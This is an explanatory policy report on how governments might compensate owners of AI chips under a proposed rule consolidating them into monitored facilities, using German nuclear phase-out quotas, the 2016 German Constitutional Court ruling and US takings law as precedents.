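# Compensation for policy-mandated power plant closures as a template for consolidating AI chips

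## What chip consolidation would take from owners, and why power plants are the comparison

Compute consolidation is a proposed rule that would require anyone who owns more than a set quantity of AI chips to keep them in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use. It comes from proposals for an international agreement to halt the development of more capable artificial intelligence. Private companies own most of the hardware the rule would cover, so a government that adopted it would have to decide whether to pay them, for which losses, and how much. Nobody has much experience of doing this with chips, but there is a good deal of experience with power plants. Germany has closed its nuclear plants and is closing its coal plants, and American utilities have retired coal plants before fully recovering their costs. In each case, somebody had to decide who would bear the loss.

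An AI chip is a processor specialised for the many multiplications that modern AI systems need. Developers use these chips for training, the long computation that sets a model's internal parameters, and for inference, running the finished model for its users. Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Each H100 draws about 700 watts. A data center is a building that supplies thousands of chips with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. The largest hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

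Proposals for verifying an AI agreement focus on AI chips because this hardware is hard to hide. Anyone can copy software, but training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips from a handful of manufacturers, and a large data center shows up in satellite images and electricity records.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that believes the premature creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. People could keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues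 concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and offer the draft as a goal to build toward.

Article V would require consolidation of any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, provided the chips share a site, a fast network or a workload. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building are enough. Each government would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every such cluster on its territory, register it (down to serial numbers where they exist) and bring it into a facility open to inspection. The threshold is 16 partly because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach the level at which training requires approval, and two years to reach the banned level. Almost no individual owns that much capacity, so the rule would not affect hobbyists.

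The effect on an owner depends on the size of the cluster. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, under private ownership, once fitted with cameras, seals and other monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into a smaller number of secure sites. A university laboratory with 64 H100s, about $2 million of hardware at 2025 prices, would ship its chips to one of these sites and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is too burdensome, because cloud computing customers already work that way.

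The draft is less settled on how fast this must happen. Article V sets 120 days for every cluster. The timetable in Appendix D has authorities monitoring sites above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows up to two years for clusters between 16 and 100. The laboratory with 64 chips could therefore have either 120 days or up to two years. Scher and colleagues note that moving the chips could take longer than finding them, because the receiving sites may first need to expand.

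### What owners would receive

Article V contains no payment term. In their commentary on it, Scher and colleagues remark that the US government might proceed under the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires compensation when the state takes private property for public use. The practical options are in Appendix D, in a short passage on "storage and compensation programs". There are four:

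- A government buys the chips outright and places them in a monitored facility.
- The owner keeps control of the chips but houses them in a monitored facility.
- The government adds an inducement such as subsidized electricity.
- The government buys broken chips at a reduced price and certifies their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

These are things that governments "may offer". The passage gives no price, no formula for reaching one, and no rule about who qualifies.

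The draft also treats compensation mainly as a way to buy cooperation, with hardly any plan for covering owners' losses. Scher and colleagues rate how much each of their tools would help domestic authorities round up clusters of different sizes. They rate payment as very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000, but give it no role at 10,000 and above. That makes sense if the aim is to get small owners to come forward, because investigators would struggle to find small clusters. The operator of a site with 100,000 chips has nothing to reveal, so on this logic the government has no need to pay, even though that operator may lose far more than the laboratory does.

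### Four kinds of loss

"Losing the chips" can mean several things, and an owner may suffer one of them without the others.

The draft agreement would mostly let owners keep legal ownership of their chips, since it does not require governments to own anything. But owners would have less control over them than they do today. Any transfer of chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the agreement's technical body, and sales to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of refusal. Owners could scrap worn-out chips only under supervision and salvage parts from them only with permission. The right to sell a chip is a large part of what it is worth to a lender, for instance, who may have to repossess it.

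Loss of location affects the smaller owners, who would pay to move their chips, lose working time during the move, and might go on paying rent for an empty server room. Some larger operators would also have to move equipment, since governments would aim to keep AI chips apart from other computers in the declared facilities, and many data centers now mix the two.

Owners of the largest clusters would mainly lose permission to use their chips as they intended. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10^24 operations per training run in under three hours. A company that built such a cluster to train models for months would still own it, in the same place, but could no longer use it for the purpose that justified the expense. The technical body could also restrict the speed of the links between chips, so that they could run models but not train them efficiently. If the available methods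 could not establish what a cluster was doing, Article VII would require the owner to switch it off, and the article provides no payment for the shutdown.

Expected future profit is the hardest of the four to measure. An AI developer spends money on chips today in the hope of selling better models later, and the draft would stop it from building them. An owner who only rents out chips for inference could gain, however. The coalition's council could cap the production of new chips, and if demand for existing AI services held up, chips already in place might become scarcer and more expensive. A scheme that paid every owner the same sum per chip would overpay those owners and underpay the developers.

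The four losses also differ in how they can be valued. The cost of the move can be taken from an invoice. Title has a market price, at least until the agreement changes the market. Valuing lost use requires estimating income under two sets of rules, and valuing lost profit requires forecasting an industry.

### The bills now before legislatures

National legislation has so far covered the use of AI systems and new construction, but not existing chips. By September 2026, bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. Alongside the permanent ban, it would pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the ceiling in the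 MIRI draft. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. The department would also have to work with the State Department toward international agreements (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

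*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, lists the ban, the pause, supervised destruction of any superintelligence, and penalties as severe as 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", but it does not mention compensation. The press release that preceded the bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not mention it either. Of the four losses, a chip owner under these provisions would lose some uses and some expected profit but would keep title and location.

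How much use of their chips owners would lose depends on a disputed definition. The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate research. If that reading is right, the ban would reach products that companies have already paid to build, and the case for compensation would be much stronger than for a ban on things that do not yet exist. The question may stay theoretical, because the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), and Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" confined to AI that builds better AI.

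An earlier Senate bill from 25 March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop data center projects until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ends the moratorium, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers with land, permits and power contracts would be the obvious losers.

### Putting a number on the loss

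The power-plant cases depend on terms that accountants and regulators use for what happens to an investment when the rules change. Suppose the laboratory bought its 64 chips for $2 million and writes them off in equal yearly amounts over five years. After two years it has recorded $800,000 of depreciation. The remaining $1.2 million is the chips' book value, which is their original cost minus the depreciation recorded so far.

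Now suppose that the laboratory rents the chips out and had expected to earn another $1.8 million from them, after running costs, over the remaining three years. Once the agreement takes effect, the uses that remain legal will bring in only $500,000. The chips have become a stranded asset, one that loses value through a change of policy before its owner has recovered the investment. The stranded cost is the part of the investment that the owner can no longer recover from sales. Here it is the $1.2 million not yet recovered less $500,000, or $700,000. The owner's expected income has fallen by $1.3 million, and the other $600,000 of that is lost profit.

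A government could defend at least two different payments as fair to an owner who keeps the chips. A payment of $700,000 would only let the owner get its money back, while $1.3 million would leave it as well off as if the agreement had never happened. Buying the chips outright at their book value of $1.2 million would leave the owner in the same position as the $700,000 payment, because the owner would also give up the $500,000 of remaining income. (The example ignores interest and any resale value.) The choice between $700,000 and $1.3 million depends on whether the owner was entitled only to get its money back or also to the profit it would have made.

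### Why power plants

Scher and colleagues draw their precedents for consolidation mainly from arms control: warships scrapped after the Washington treaty of 1922, missiles counted under the START treaties, and chemical weapons plants declared to inspectors. Governments owned most of these things, so the precedents are useful for planning inspections but of little help in deciding what to pay chip owners.

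Nuclear and coal plants are a closer comparison. They cost hundreds of millions or billions to build and take decades to pay back. Their owners built them lawfully, with the state's permission and often its encouragement. Most could have kept running when governments decided to close them. The reason for closing them was the danger to other people from nuclear accidents, radioactive waste and carbon dioxide. The operator of a large AI data center would be in much the same position under a consolidation agreement. Power companies also sued, bargained and submitted bids, so there is a public record of what they asked for and what they got.

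| Asset | Instrument | Payer | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear plants, 2002 | Fixed quota of remaining output, which owners could trade | Nobody, in cash | About 2,620 terawatt-hours of permitted generation |
| German nuclear plants, 2021 | Settlement with four utilities | Federal government | About €2.4 billion |
| German hard-coal plants, first auction, 2020 | Auction won by the lowest requests for payment | Federal government | About €317 million |
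| German lignite plants and mines | Negotiated contracts with two operators | Federal government | Up to €4.35 billion |
| Past investments of California's utilities, 1997 | Bonds to recover stranded costs | Electricity customers | About $6 billion |
| San Juan coal plant, New Mexico, 2023 | Bonds to pay off the retired plant | The utility's customers | About $343 million |

The amounts are not comparable across rows. The New Mexico bonds mostly repaid book value, while bids in the German auction were the sums owners would accept to close their plants. The 2002 quota gave owners the right to keep earning for a while.

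## Tradable production quotas in Germany's 2002 nuclear agreement

Germany's first plan for closing its nuclear plants involved no cash payment to their owners. In June 2000 the federal government and the four largest utilities agreed how much more electricity each reactor could generate, called its residual electricity volume, and in 2002 parliament wrote these volumes into law. A reactor lost its right to operate once it had used up its volume, not on a date set by the agreement or the law. Owners could transfer unused volume from one reactor to another.

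The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 had promised to end nuclear power by law without paying compensation. The utilities could threaten to claim billions if parliament acted alone. *Rechtsprobleme der Strommengenübertragung Gemäß § 7 Abs. 1b bis 1d AtGesetz* (Wieland, 2007), a legal opinion for the environment ministry, describes how the two sides reached agreement. In December 1998 the heads of the four companies accepted that the decision belonged to the government, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder promised to protect their existing investments by giving the reactors enough time to run. The negotiators later chose to limit each reactor's output instead of its years of operation, so that a reactor would not lose any of its allowance while it was shut down for repairs or on a regulator's orders.

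### The 32-year formula

The text of the agreement, published by the Bundesregierung (2000), sets out the calculation for each reactor:

1. Take a standard life of 32 years from the start of commercial operation, and count how much of it remained on 1 January 2000.
2. Average the reactor's five best years of output between 1990 and 1999.
3. Add 5.5%, mainly for technical improvements and changes in the electricity market.
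4. Multiply this yearly output by the remaining life.

The Brokdorf reactor, for example, began commercial operation on 22 December 1986, according to Lexmea's copy of the law, *AtG Atomgesetz*. Its 32 years would have ended in December 2018, so it had almost 19 years left. It received a quota of 217.88 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours), about 11.5 TWh for each remaining year.

The electricity volumes listed by the federal environment ministry add up to 2,623.31 terawatt-hours (TWh). For the 19 reactors still in service, this meant nearly 15 more years of output on average.

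The choice of 32 years also determined which of the owners' losses the agreement covered. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur geordneten Beendigung der Kernenergienutzung* (2001), the bill that put the agreement into law, 32 years was long enough for owners to recover their investment and make a reasonable profit. The reactors could have run for longer, and their licences had no end date. In the terms used for the laboratory with 64 chips, the owners recovered their stranded cost and part of their lost profit, but only by continuing to operate the reactors.

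The government also promised not to disturb the reactors' operation, tighten the existing safety standard or single out nuclear power for taxes. The utilities accepted a tenfold increase in their required accident cover, to 5 billion marks, and agreed to build storage for spent fuel at or near their plants.

### Who could transfer volume to whom

The rules for transfers depended on which of the two reactors was older:

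- Owners could move volume from an older reactor to a newer one without permission. They had a week to notify the Federal Office for Radiation Protection.
- A transfer from a newer reactor to an older one needed the consent of the environment ministry, with the agreement of the Chancellery and the economics ministry.
- If the newer reactor closed for good and its owner had applied to decommission it, the owner could pass its volume to an older one without consent.

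The rules favoured newer reactors because they generally had stronger protection against events such as an aircraft crash. Under the original agreement, a joint group of three company and three government members would have decided on the exceptions, but the law gave that decision to the ministries alone.

The quota was cheap to enforce. Each reactor needed a calibrated electricity meter, which independent experts checked every year, and an auditor certified the year's output. Owners reported their output monthly, and the radiation office published the remaining quota. The bill's drafters expected the office to process the monthly reports without extra staff. Running a reactor after it had used up its quota would be a crime.

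An example with two reactors shows why owners might want to trade. Stade, which opened in 1972, had an actual quota of 23.18 TWh, enough to last until about May 2004. Suppose, using invented margins, that Stade earns €5 per megawatt-hour over the costs it would save by closing, while Brokdorf earns €15. If Stade uses its own quota, it earns about €116 million. If it closes at the start of 2000 and transfers the whole quota to Brokdorf, Brokdorf can run for two more years and earn €348 million from the same amount of electricity. If the reactors have separate owners, any price between €5 and €15 per megawatt-hour would leave both better off. Trading therefore tends to close the least valuable plants first, and the government doesn't have to find out which they are.

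That calculation ignores interest, which matters a good deal because Brokdorf could not use the extra volume until its own had run out, nearly 19 years later. At 5% interest, the gain from the transfer falls from €232 million to about €27 million in 2000 euros. A smaller difference in margins would not have justified closing Stade early.

### Volume in exchange for a lawsuit

One reactor, Mülheim-Kärlich in Rhineland-Palatinate, received a production quota even though it was not running. RWE, one of the four utilities, had finished it in 1986. After a trial period of nearly two years, the plant had operated normally for only 100 days when the Federal Administrative Court annulled its first permit in 1988. A court annulled the replacement permit in 1995 because the authorities had not properly examined the earthquake risk, and that ruling was upheld on appeal in 1998. RWE also sued the state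 for damages over the faulty first permit. In 1997, the Federal Court of Justice ruled partly in RWE's favor and sent the case back to a lower court.

In the 2000 agreement, RWE dropped the lawsuit and its permit application for Mülheim-Kärlich in return for 107.25 TWh to use in other reactors, equal to more than nine years of output from the Brokdorf reactor. The ordinary formula could not have produced this figure, because Mülheim-Kärlich generated nothing in the 1990s. RWE could transfer the volume to six newer reactors, and up to a fifth of it to its own older reactor, Biblis B.

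The deal spared Rhineland-Palatinate a possible payment but allowed more nuclear generation elsewhere. Wieland acknowledges that nobody knew in 2000 whether Mülheim-Kärlich would ever run again, so the extra volume may have added to the total risk that the phase-out was supposed to limit. The federal government later agreed to pay RWE €860 million for 25.90 TWh of this volume, according to the Bundesumweltministerium.

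### Holding out for an election

The quota gave owners a reason to trade, but also a reason to wait for the 2009 election. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, who governed together from 2005, disagreed about nuclear power and so left the 2000 agreement alone, but a different majority after the election might overturn it. Four old reactors were due to use up their production quotas before then.

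| Reactor | Volume from 2000 (TWh) | End of the 32 years | Extra volume requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A | 62.00 | February 2007 | 30 TWh from Mülheim-Kärlich, or else from Emsland |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | 57.35 | December 2008 | 46.9 TWh from Neckarwestheim 2 |
| Biblis B | 81.46 | January 2009 | None |
| Brunsbüttel | 47.67 | February 2009 | 15 TWh from Mülheim-Kärlich |

Wieland describes the three requests that the operators made between September 2006 and March 2007. Each would have kept an older reactor open, the opposite of what the agreement's drafters had expected trading to do. He also cites a June 2006 report in *Financial Times Deutschland* that the utilities were discussing a chain of swaps, in which RWE would move Mülheim-Kärlich volume to Biblis B and pass volume on to Vattenfall's Brunsbüttel so that neither reactor closed before the election.

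The law did not specify whether a reactor could pass on volume it had received from another. Wieland argued that the law did not allow this, and that Mülheim-Kärlich's volume could go only to the reactors named in the law. His client was the ministry that had to rule on the requests, while RWE and Vattenfall had paid for a legal opinion with a more permissive interpretation. The ministry refused all three requests. In March 2009 the Federal Administrative Court agreed that Mülheim-Kärlich's volume could not go to Biblis A or Brunsbüttel.

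The four reactors nevertheless outlasted the September 2009 election, so they must have generated less than the formula assumed. Even without the 5.5% supplement, output at the average of their five best years would have used up all four volumes by mid-August 2009. This suggests, but does not prove, that the owners slowed or idled them on purpose. No reactor matches its best years every year, and repairs save volume just as a deliberate slowdown does. Brunsbüttel, for instance, went offline after a fault in 2007 and had not restarted by the election. The transfer requests are better evidence of what the owners wanted.

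The operators had reason to wait because an open reactor would benefit from a change in the law and a closed one probably would not. The new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Elften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, added a second set of volumes to the table in the 2002 law. The extension took effect in December 2010 without the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. *Antrag auf Normenkontrolle des Gesetzes zur Laufzeitverlaengerung der Atomkraftwerke im Wortlaut* (2011), published by Rhineland-Palatinate's environment ministry (MKUEM), is an application for constitutional review of the extension. The Fukushima accident began in Japan eleven days after the date of the application. Parliament cancelled the extension that summer and set fixed closing dates for the first time.

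The quota did secure the utilities' consent to the phase-out itself, even though the agreement, on Wieland's reading, bound nobody. It included no formal waiver of claims, only a statement that both sides assumed none would arise. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) records that three of the four big energy groups challenged the 2011 law in the Constitutional Court but did not challenge the basic decision of 2002.

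The agreement could not stop a later parliament from changing the exit. Parliament postponed it within nine years, although the drafters of the 2001 bill had called it effectively irreversible. The production volumes kept some legal weight, because the court later held that they shared in the plants' constitutional protection, though they were not property in their own right.

### A quota of computing time

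A similar scheme for chips would give each registered cluster a fixed amount of computing, which its owner could use or sell. The laboratory with 64 H100s had three years left before it finished writing them off. Running day and night, the chips would deliver about 1.68 million H100-hours in that time. The laboratory could be given a quota of that size, and it could either use the hours and then have to stop, or sell them and give up its chips early. Either way, the government would not need to pay the laboratory.

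Computing would be harder to meter than a reactor's output. An inspector could count H100-hours from the number of chips and the time they were switched on, with a conversion factor for other types of chip, but an idle chip would use up the allowance as fast as a busy one. Counting the operations performed would be a better measure, but inspectors would need trustworthy records from the chips or their software, and a rule for comparing operations of different numerical precision. Inspectors could not tell from either number whether a cluster was training a new model or running an old one. German regulators did not have this problem because they did not need to know how the electricity was used.

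A more basic objection is that a quota limits total output, while the MIRI draft addresses harm that a single large training run could cause. Each additional year of running a reactor adds some accident risk and some waste, so limiting a reactor's total output roughly limits its total hazard. At the draft's rates, a training run of 10^24 operations, the level at which the ban begins, takes about 280,000 H100-hours. The laboratory's allowance would cover six such runs, or one run six times as large. The three-year allowance of a cluster with 100,000 H100s would cover more than 9,000 such runs.

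Trading would make this worse if it followed the German pattern. In Germany, production volume moved most easily to newer reactors, which were also safer. Computing time is most valuable on the newest and largest clusters, but a dangerous training run would also be easiest there. A quota could therefore supplement the draft's limit on individual runs but not replace it. Since the draft doesn't limit the total use of existing AI systems, a quota on all computing would also take more from owners than the draft does.

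A quota might still help with the smallest clusters, which are the hardest for authorities to find. A government could give their owners an allowance that they may sell only to a monitored site, and only when they hand over their chips. The buyer would still be subject to the limit on individual runs. Owners would then have a reason to come forward early, and computing would shift toward monitored sites.

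The allowances would also need an expiry date. Otherwise an owner who expected the agreement to collapse could save its hours and begin a large run as soon as the limits disappeared. Idle chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, which would discourage some of this, but less so if the agreement also capped the production of new chips. However, with an expiry date, honest owners would lose computing time whenever a fault or an inspection shut down their chips. The German negotiators had chosen production volumes over closure dates to avoid this kind of loss.

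## When losing the use of an asset requires payment: the 2016 German ruling

On 28 October 2010 the Bundestag voted to extend the reactors' lives by eight to 14 years, according to Wallrabenstein's *Verfassungsmäßigkeit Atomausstieg* (2011). On 11 March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima. Five days later the environment ministry announced a moratorium, which temporarily shut down the oldest German reactors. Courts later found the shutdown unlawful. A new law that took effect on 6 August cancelled the extra electricity volumes, closed eight reactors at once and set closing dates for the other nine, the last of them at the end of 2022. The volumes from 2002 remained valid, but the owners now had to use them before the closing dates.

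E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, arguing that it expropriated them. EnBW, the fourth large operator, did not join the challenge. The state of Baden-Württemberg, then under a Green-led government, owned 45% of EnBW, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim*. The companies wanted roughly €19 billion, according to a *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* figure cited in Wehrmann's *Germany's constitutional court backs speedy nuclear exit* (2016).

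The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) rejected the claim of expropriation and upheld the faster exit, but ordered parliament to make up for two of the losses it had caused. The reasoning matters for AI chips because consolidation would mostly leave owners with their property but restrict how they can use it.

### Why closing the plants was not expropriation

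Article 14 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects property but lets parliament define what owners may do with it. For the nuclear companies, it protected the sites, the reactors and the ability to use them. It did not protect hopes of future revenue and profit, or the operating licences as such, because a licence is only the state's permission to do something dangerous. Property has its strongest protection where it secures someone's personal freedom, and less where the public depends on it or could suffer from it. The public depended on nuclear plants and could also suffer from them, so parliament had unusually wide discretion over them.

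In an expropriation, the state takes property for itself or for a third party, and it must always pay compensation. The companies argued that parliament had partially expropriated them by taking away years of operation. The court disagreed, holding that a limit on use is not an expropriation, even if it leaves the owner with no use at all. Expropriation also requires that someone acquire what the owner loses, a point on which the court's earlier rulings had been inconsistent. Parliament had closed the reactors, but neither the state nor anyone else had acquired them.

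The court had practical reasons for defining expropriation so narrowly. Over the decades it had extended the protection of property to shares, copyrights, patents and social insurance claims, and parliament needs room to adjust the rules for such different things. Also, when a state takes away property it doesn't want for itself, it often does so because something is wrong with the property. The court's examples included restrictions on certain dog breeds and the confiscation of criminals' gains.

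The state still cannot always take away the use of property without payment. If a law deprives owners of specific property and nobody acquires it, parliament has to examine with particular care whether the law is acceptable only with some form of settlement. The test is whether the burden on owners is proportionate to the public benefit. This depends partly on how far the owners are responsible for the problem the law addresses and whether the state gave them reason to rely on the old rules. Parliament should try exemptions or transition periods before turning to money. Owners who think a law is disproportionate have to challenge the law itself and cannot accept it and then claim compensation.

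### Public fear without new evidence

The companies also called the reversal irrational. In late 2010 parliament had accepted the known risk of German reactors for another 12 years on average. A few months later it decided the same risk was unacceptable, although Fukushima had revealed nothing new about the safety of German plants.

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that there was no new finding and held that parliament did not need one. The reactors had always carried some risk of a severe accident, and closing them 12 years earlier would reduce that risk even if the accident in Japan had revealed nothing new. How much of this risk to tolerate was a political decision, especially for a technology whose accidents are extremely unlikely but could be extremely damaging, because using such a technology depends on public acceptance. Parliament could therefore respond to an event that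 had only made people more aware of the danger.

The court limited the weight that public fear could carry. It declined to say in general how far fear alone could justify a serious interference with property, and it required the fear to rest on a realistically recognisable danger. It added that if a policy reversal devalues investments that deserve protection, the wish to follow a change in public values "will often not sustain sudden changes of policy".

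A government that banned large AI training runs would probably face the same complaint, since it would be forbidding something it had recently allowed or even encouraged. On the German court's reasoning, it would not have to wait for a new scientific result. But the comparison is weaker because people dispute whether the danger from superintelligence is real, whereas everyone agreed that a reactor could melt down and disputed only how likely this was and whether to accept the risk. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. A court that accepted this figure would have a far stronger reason to uphold a ban than the German judges had, but a court that considered it speculation might ask for more evidence than they did.

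### No payment for the 2010 extensions

The companies received no compensation for their largest loss, the more than 1,804 TWh of extra generation that Parliament had cancelled. This was almost twice what remained of the 2002 volumes when the extension took effect.

The court reasoned that the companies had not earned this volume. Parliament had granted it for reasons of energy and climate policy, not as a return on particular investments or as compensation for some other restriction. The companies had also had little time to adapt to it, because the extension appeared in the law gazette on 13 December 2010 and the moratorium came the following March. The court weighed this weak claim against 12 fewer years of nuclear risk per reactor and concluded that no payment was required.

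### The unused volumes from 2002

The court treated the 2002 volumes very differently because parliament had granted them to make the original phase-out fair. They made up for the owners' loss of the right to run their reactors indefinitely. To end such a transitional arrangement early, a state must show that keeping it would seriously harm important public interests, and a changed view of the risk is not enough to show this.

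The closing dates left two companies with more volume than they could use and the other two with room to spare:

| Company | Position under the 2011 closing dates | Share of its 2002 volume | Share of what it had left at the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | About 46 TWh it could not use | About 30% | About 66% |
| RWE | 36 to 42 TWh it could not use | 5% to 6% | 19% to 22% |
| E.ON | Spare capacity of more than 35 TWh | None lost | None lost |
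| EnBW | Spare capacity of at least 9 TWh | None lost | None lost |

Together, RWE and Vattenfall would lose between 81 and 88 terawatt-hours, depending on how much the remaining reactors were forecast to run.

The 2002 law allowed the two companies to sell the surplus, but the court considered it unreasonable to expect them to. Only E.ON and EnBW could use more volume, and they had room for perhaps half of it. They would also have known that the sellers had no other buyers, so they could largely have set the price. The court therefore counted only what each company could generate in reactors that it wholly or partly owned.

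The court also compared the companies' loss with the extra risk of letting them generate the electricity at stake. That electricity equalled about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, while the whole 2002 allocation came to about 262 reactor-years. Parliament could have avoided the problem by distributing the closing dates differently, without moving the final one.

RWE's surplus came mostly from Mülheim-Kärlich, where about 99 of the 107 TWh were still unused in August 2011. The court thought this volume deserved, if anything, more protection than the rest, because RWE had dropped its lawsuit to get it. Similarly, if a government persuades chip owners to drop their claims in exchange for future rights, withdrawing those rights later will be expensive.

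### Krümmel

Vattenfall's loss came mainly from Krümmel, a reactor it owned equally with E.ON. Krümmel had started operating in March 1984 and was among the eight reactors that closed immediately. It had run for 27.36 years, over four and a half years less than the 32 used to calculate the 2002 electricity volumes. No other reactor fell far short, and parliament had said it meant to preserve the 32 years for everyone.

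The Federal Constitutional Court rejected every possible justification for closing Krümmel early. Nobody had shown that an early closure was necessary to secure the electricity supply. Krümmel's age did not justify it, because Grafenrheinfeld was older and had been given a later closure date. Krümmel belonged to a line of boiling-water reactors that had reported more incidents than others, but nobody had identified a current defect in Krümmel itself.

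Krümmel still had 88 TWh left partly because it had been out of service for a long time before 2011. The court did not hold this against the owners, because the 2002 law had limited their output without setting a deadline, so they could take their time over repairs. It also saw no sign that they had deliberately tried to delay the phase-out. Owners who had used up their volume quickly had nothing left to claim for. If a government gives chip owners a quota of computing time and later replaces it with a closing date, owners who saved their hours will have the larger claim.

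### Money spent in reliance on the extension

Parliament could cancel the 2010 extension without paying for the lost electricity, but it had to take into account what owners had spent because of the extension. The court called this spending "frustrated investments", meaning investments made in justified reliance on a law that became worthless when the law changed. The reliance was justified because parliament had presented nuclear power as a bridge to other energy sources, and the owners did not have to expect it to change its policy before the next election.

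The companies could rely on the extension for less than five months, from the Bundestag's vote on 28 October 2010 to the moratorium notice of 16 March 2011. (The Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), gives the date of the vote as 8 December, which is the date of the law.) The coalition agreement of October 2009 had promised longer lives for the reactors, and the bill reached parliament in September 2010, but companies that invested because of either did so at their own risk. The dispute over whether the extension needed the Bundesrat's consent made no difference, because companies may rely on a law until the Constitutional Court strikes it down.

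E.ON and RWE described investments at Isar 1 and Unterweser, and argued that without the extension Biblis A would have closed in mid-2011 with no further refitting. The court found this enough to show that parliament should have provided for such cases, but it did not decide what any of them was worth. It also ruled out paying twice for investments an owner had made to use its 2002 volume, because the remedy for the lost volume already covered them.

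### Why payment could be less than full value

The closing dates stayed in force, and parliament had until 30 June 2018 to correct the law. It could compensate for the unused 2002 volumes by extending the lives of particular reactors, guaranteeing a sale to other companies on reasonable terms, or paying money. It could compensate for the frustrated investments by extending reactor lives or paying money.

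Under paragraph 404 of the judgment, a payment for the lost volumes has to be large enough to make the burden on the owners reasonable, but it does not have to match the full value of what they lost. The court had already found that there was no expropriation, so the state was not buying anything and did not owe a purchase price. The payment only had to make an otherwise excessive restriction acceptable, and less than the full value might be enough for that.

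The court did not say how much smaller the payment could be. It had also objected that RWE and Vattenfall were worse off than their competitors, and a steep discount would have kept them at that disadvantage. Paragraph 404 is therefore better read as giving parliament some discretion over the amount, but not permission to pay a token sum. Germany's environment ministry later cited the paragraph when drafting the law that was meant to carry out the ruling.

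The agreement cost the laboratory with 64 H100s $1.3 million in expected income, of which $700,000 was investment it had not yet recovered. If the government had formally guaranteed the laboratory three more years of unrestricted use in return for an earlier concession, and then broken the guarantee, a payment somewhat below $1.3 million could be adequate under paragraph 404. If the laboratory had only assumed that the rules would stay the same, it would have no similar claim to the lost profit. It might recover part of the $700,000, or nothing.

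Both sides welcomed parts of the ruling. Wehrmann quotes Environment Minister Barbara Hendricks as saying that the companies' "billion-euro demands are done for". Patrick Graichen, head of the think tank Agora Energiewende at the time, estimated the companies' compensable losses at €1 billion to €2 billion at most, around a tenth of what they had reportedly wanted. The court ordered the federal government to reimburse a third of RWE's and Vattenfall's legal expenses and a quarter of E.ON's.

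### How American law draws the line

American law makes a similar distinction between taking property and limiting its use, but it has no equivalent of paragraph 404. If a measure counts as a taking under the Fifth Amendment, the government owes just compensation, normally the market value of what it took, and otherwise it owes nothing.

Physical appropriation is the clearest case. A federal programme to stabilise prices required raisin growers to give up part of their crop in some years without payment. A federal committee received title to these raisins, according to the New Hampshire Municipal Association's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. The government then disposed of them in ways that did not affect the domestic price, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Takings Clause* (2015). In *Horne*, the US Supreme Court (2015) held that this was a taking, and that the Fifth Amendment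 protects movable property just as it protects land. Growers were entitled to any net proceeds from the sale of the raisins, but this only counted toward the compensation. The government also could not require growers to give up the raisins as a condition of selling the rest across state lines.

Whether a limit on use requires compensation is harder to predict. Musser (2026) describes two tests in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. A regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use is a taking, although judges disagree about whether this rule applies to anything except land. For other regulations, courts use three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the loss of value, the interference with reasonable investment expectations, and whether the measure resembles an outright seizure. In that case, the Supreme Court refused compensation to the owners of Grand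 Central Terminal after New York prevented them from building an office tower above it.

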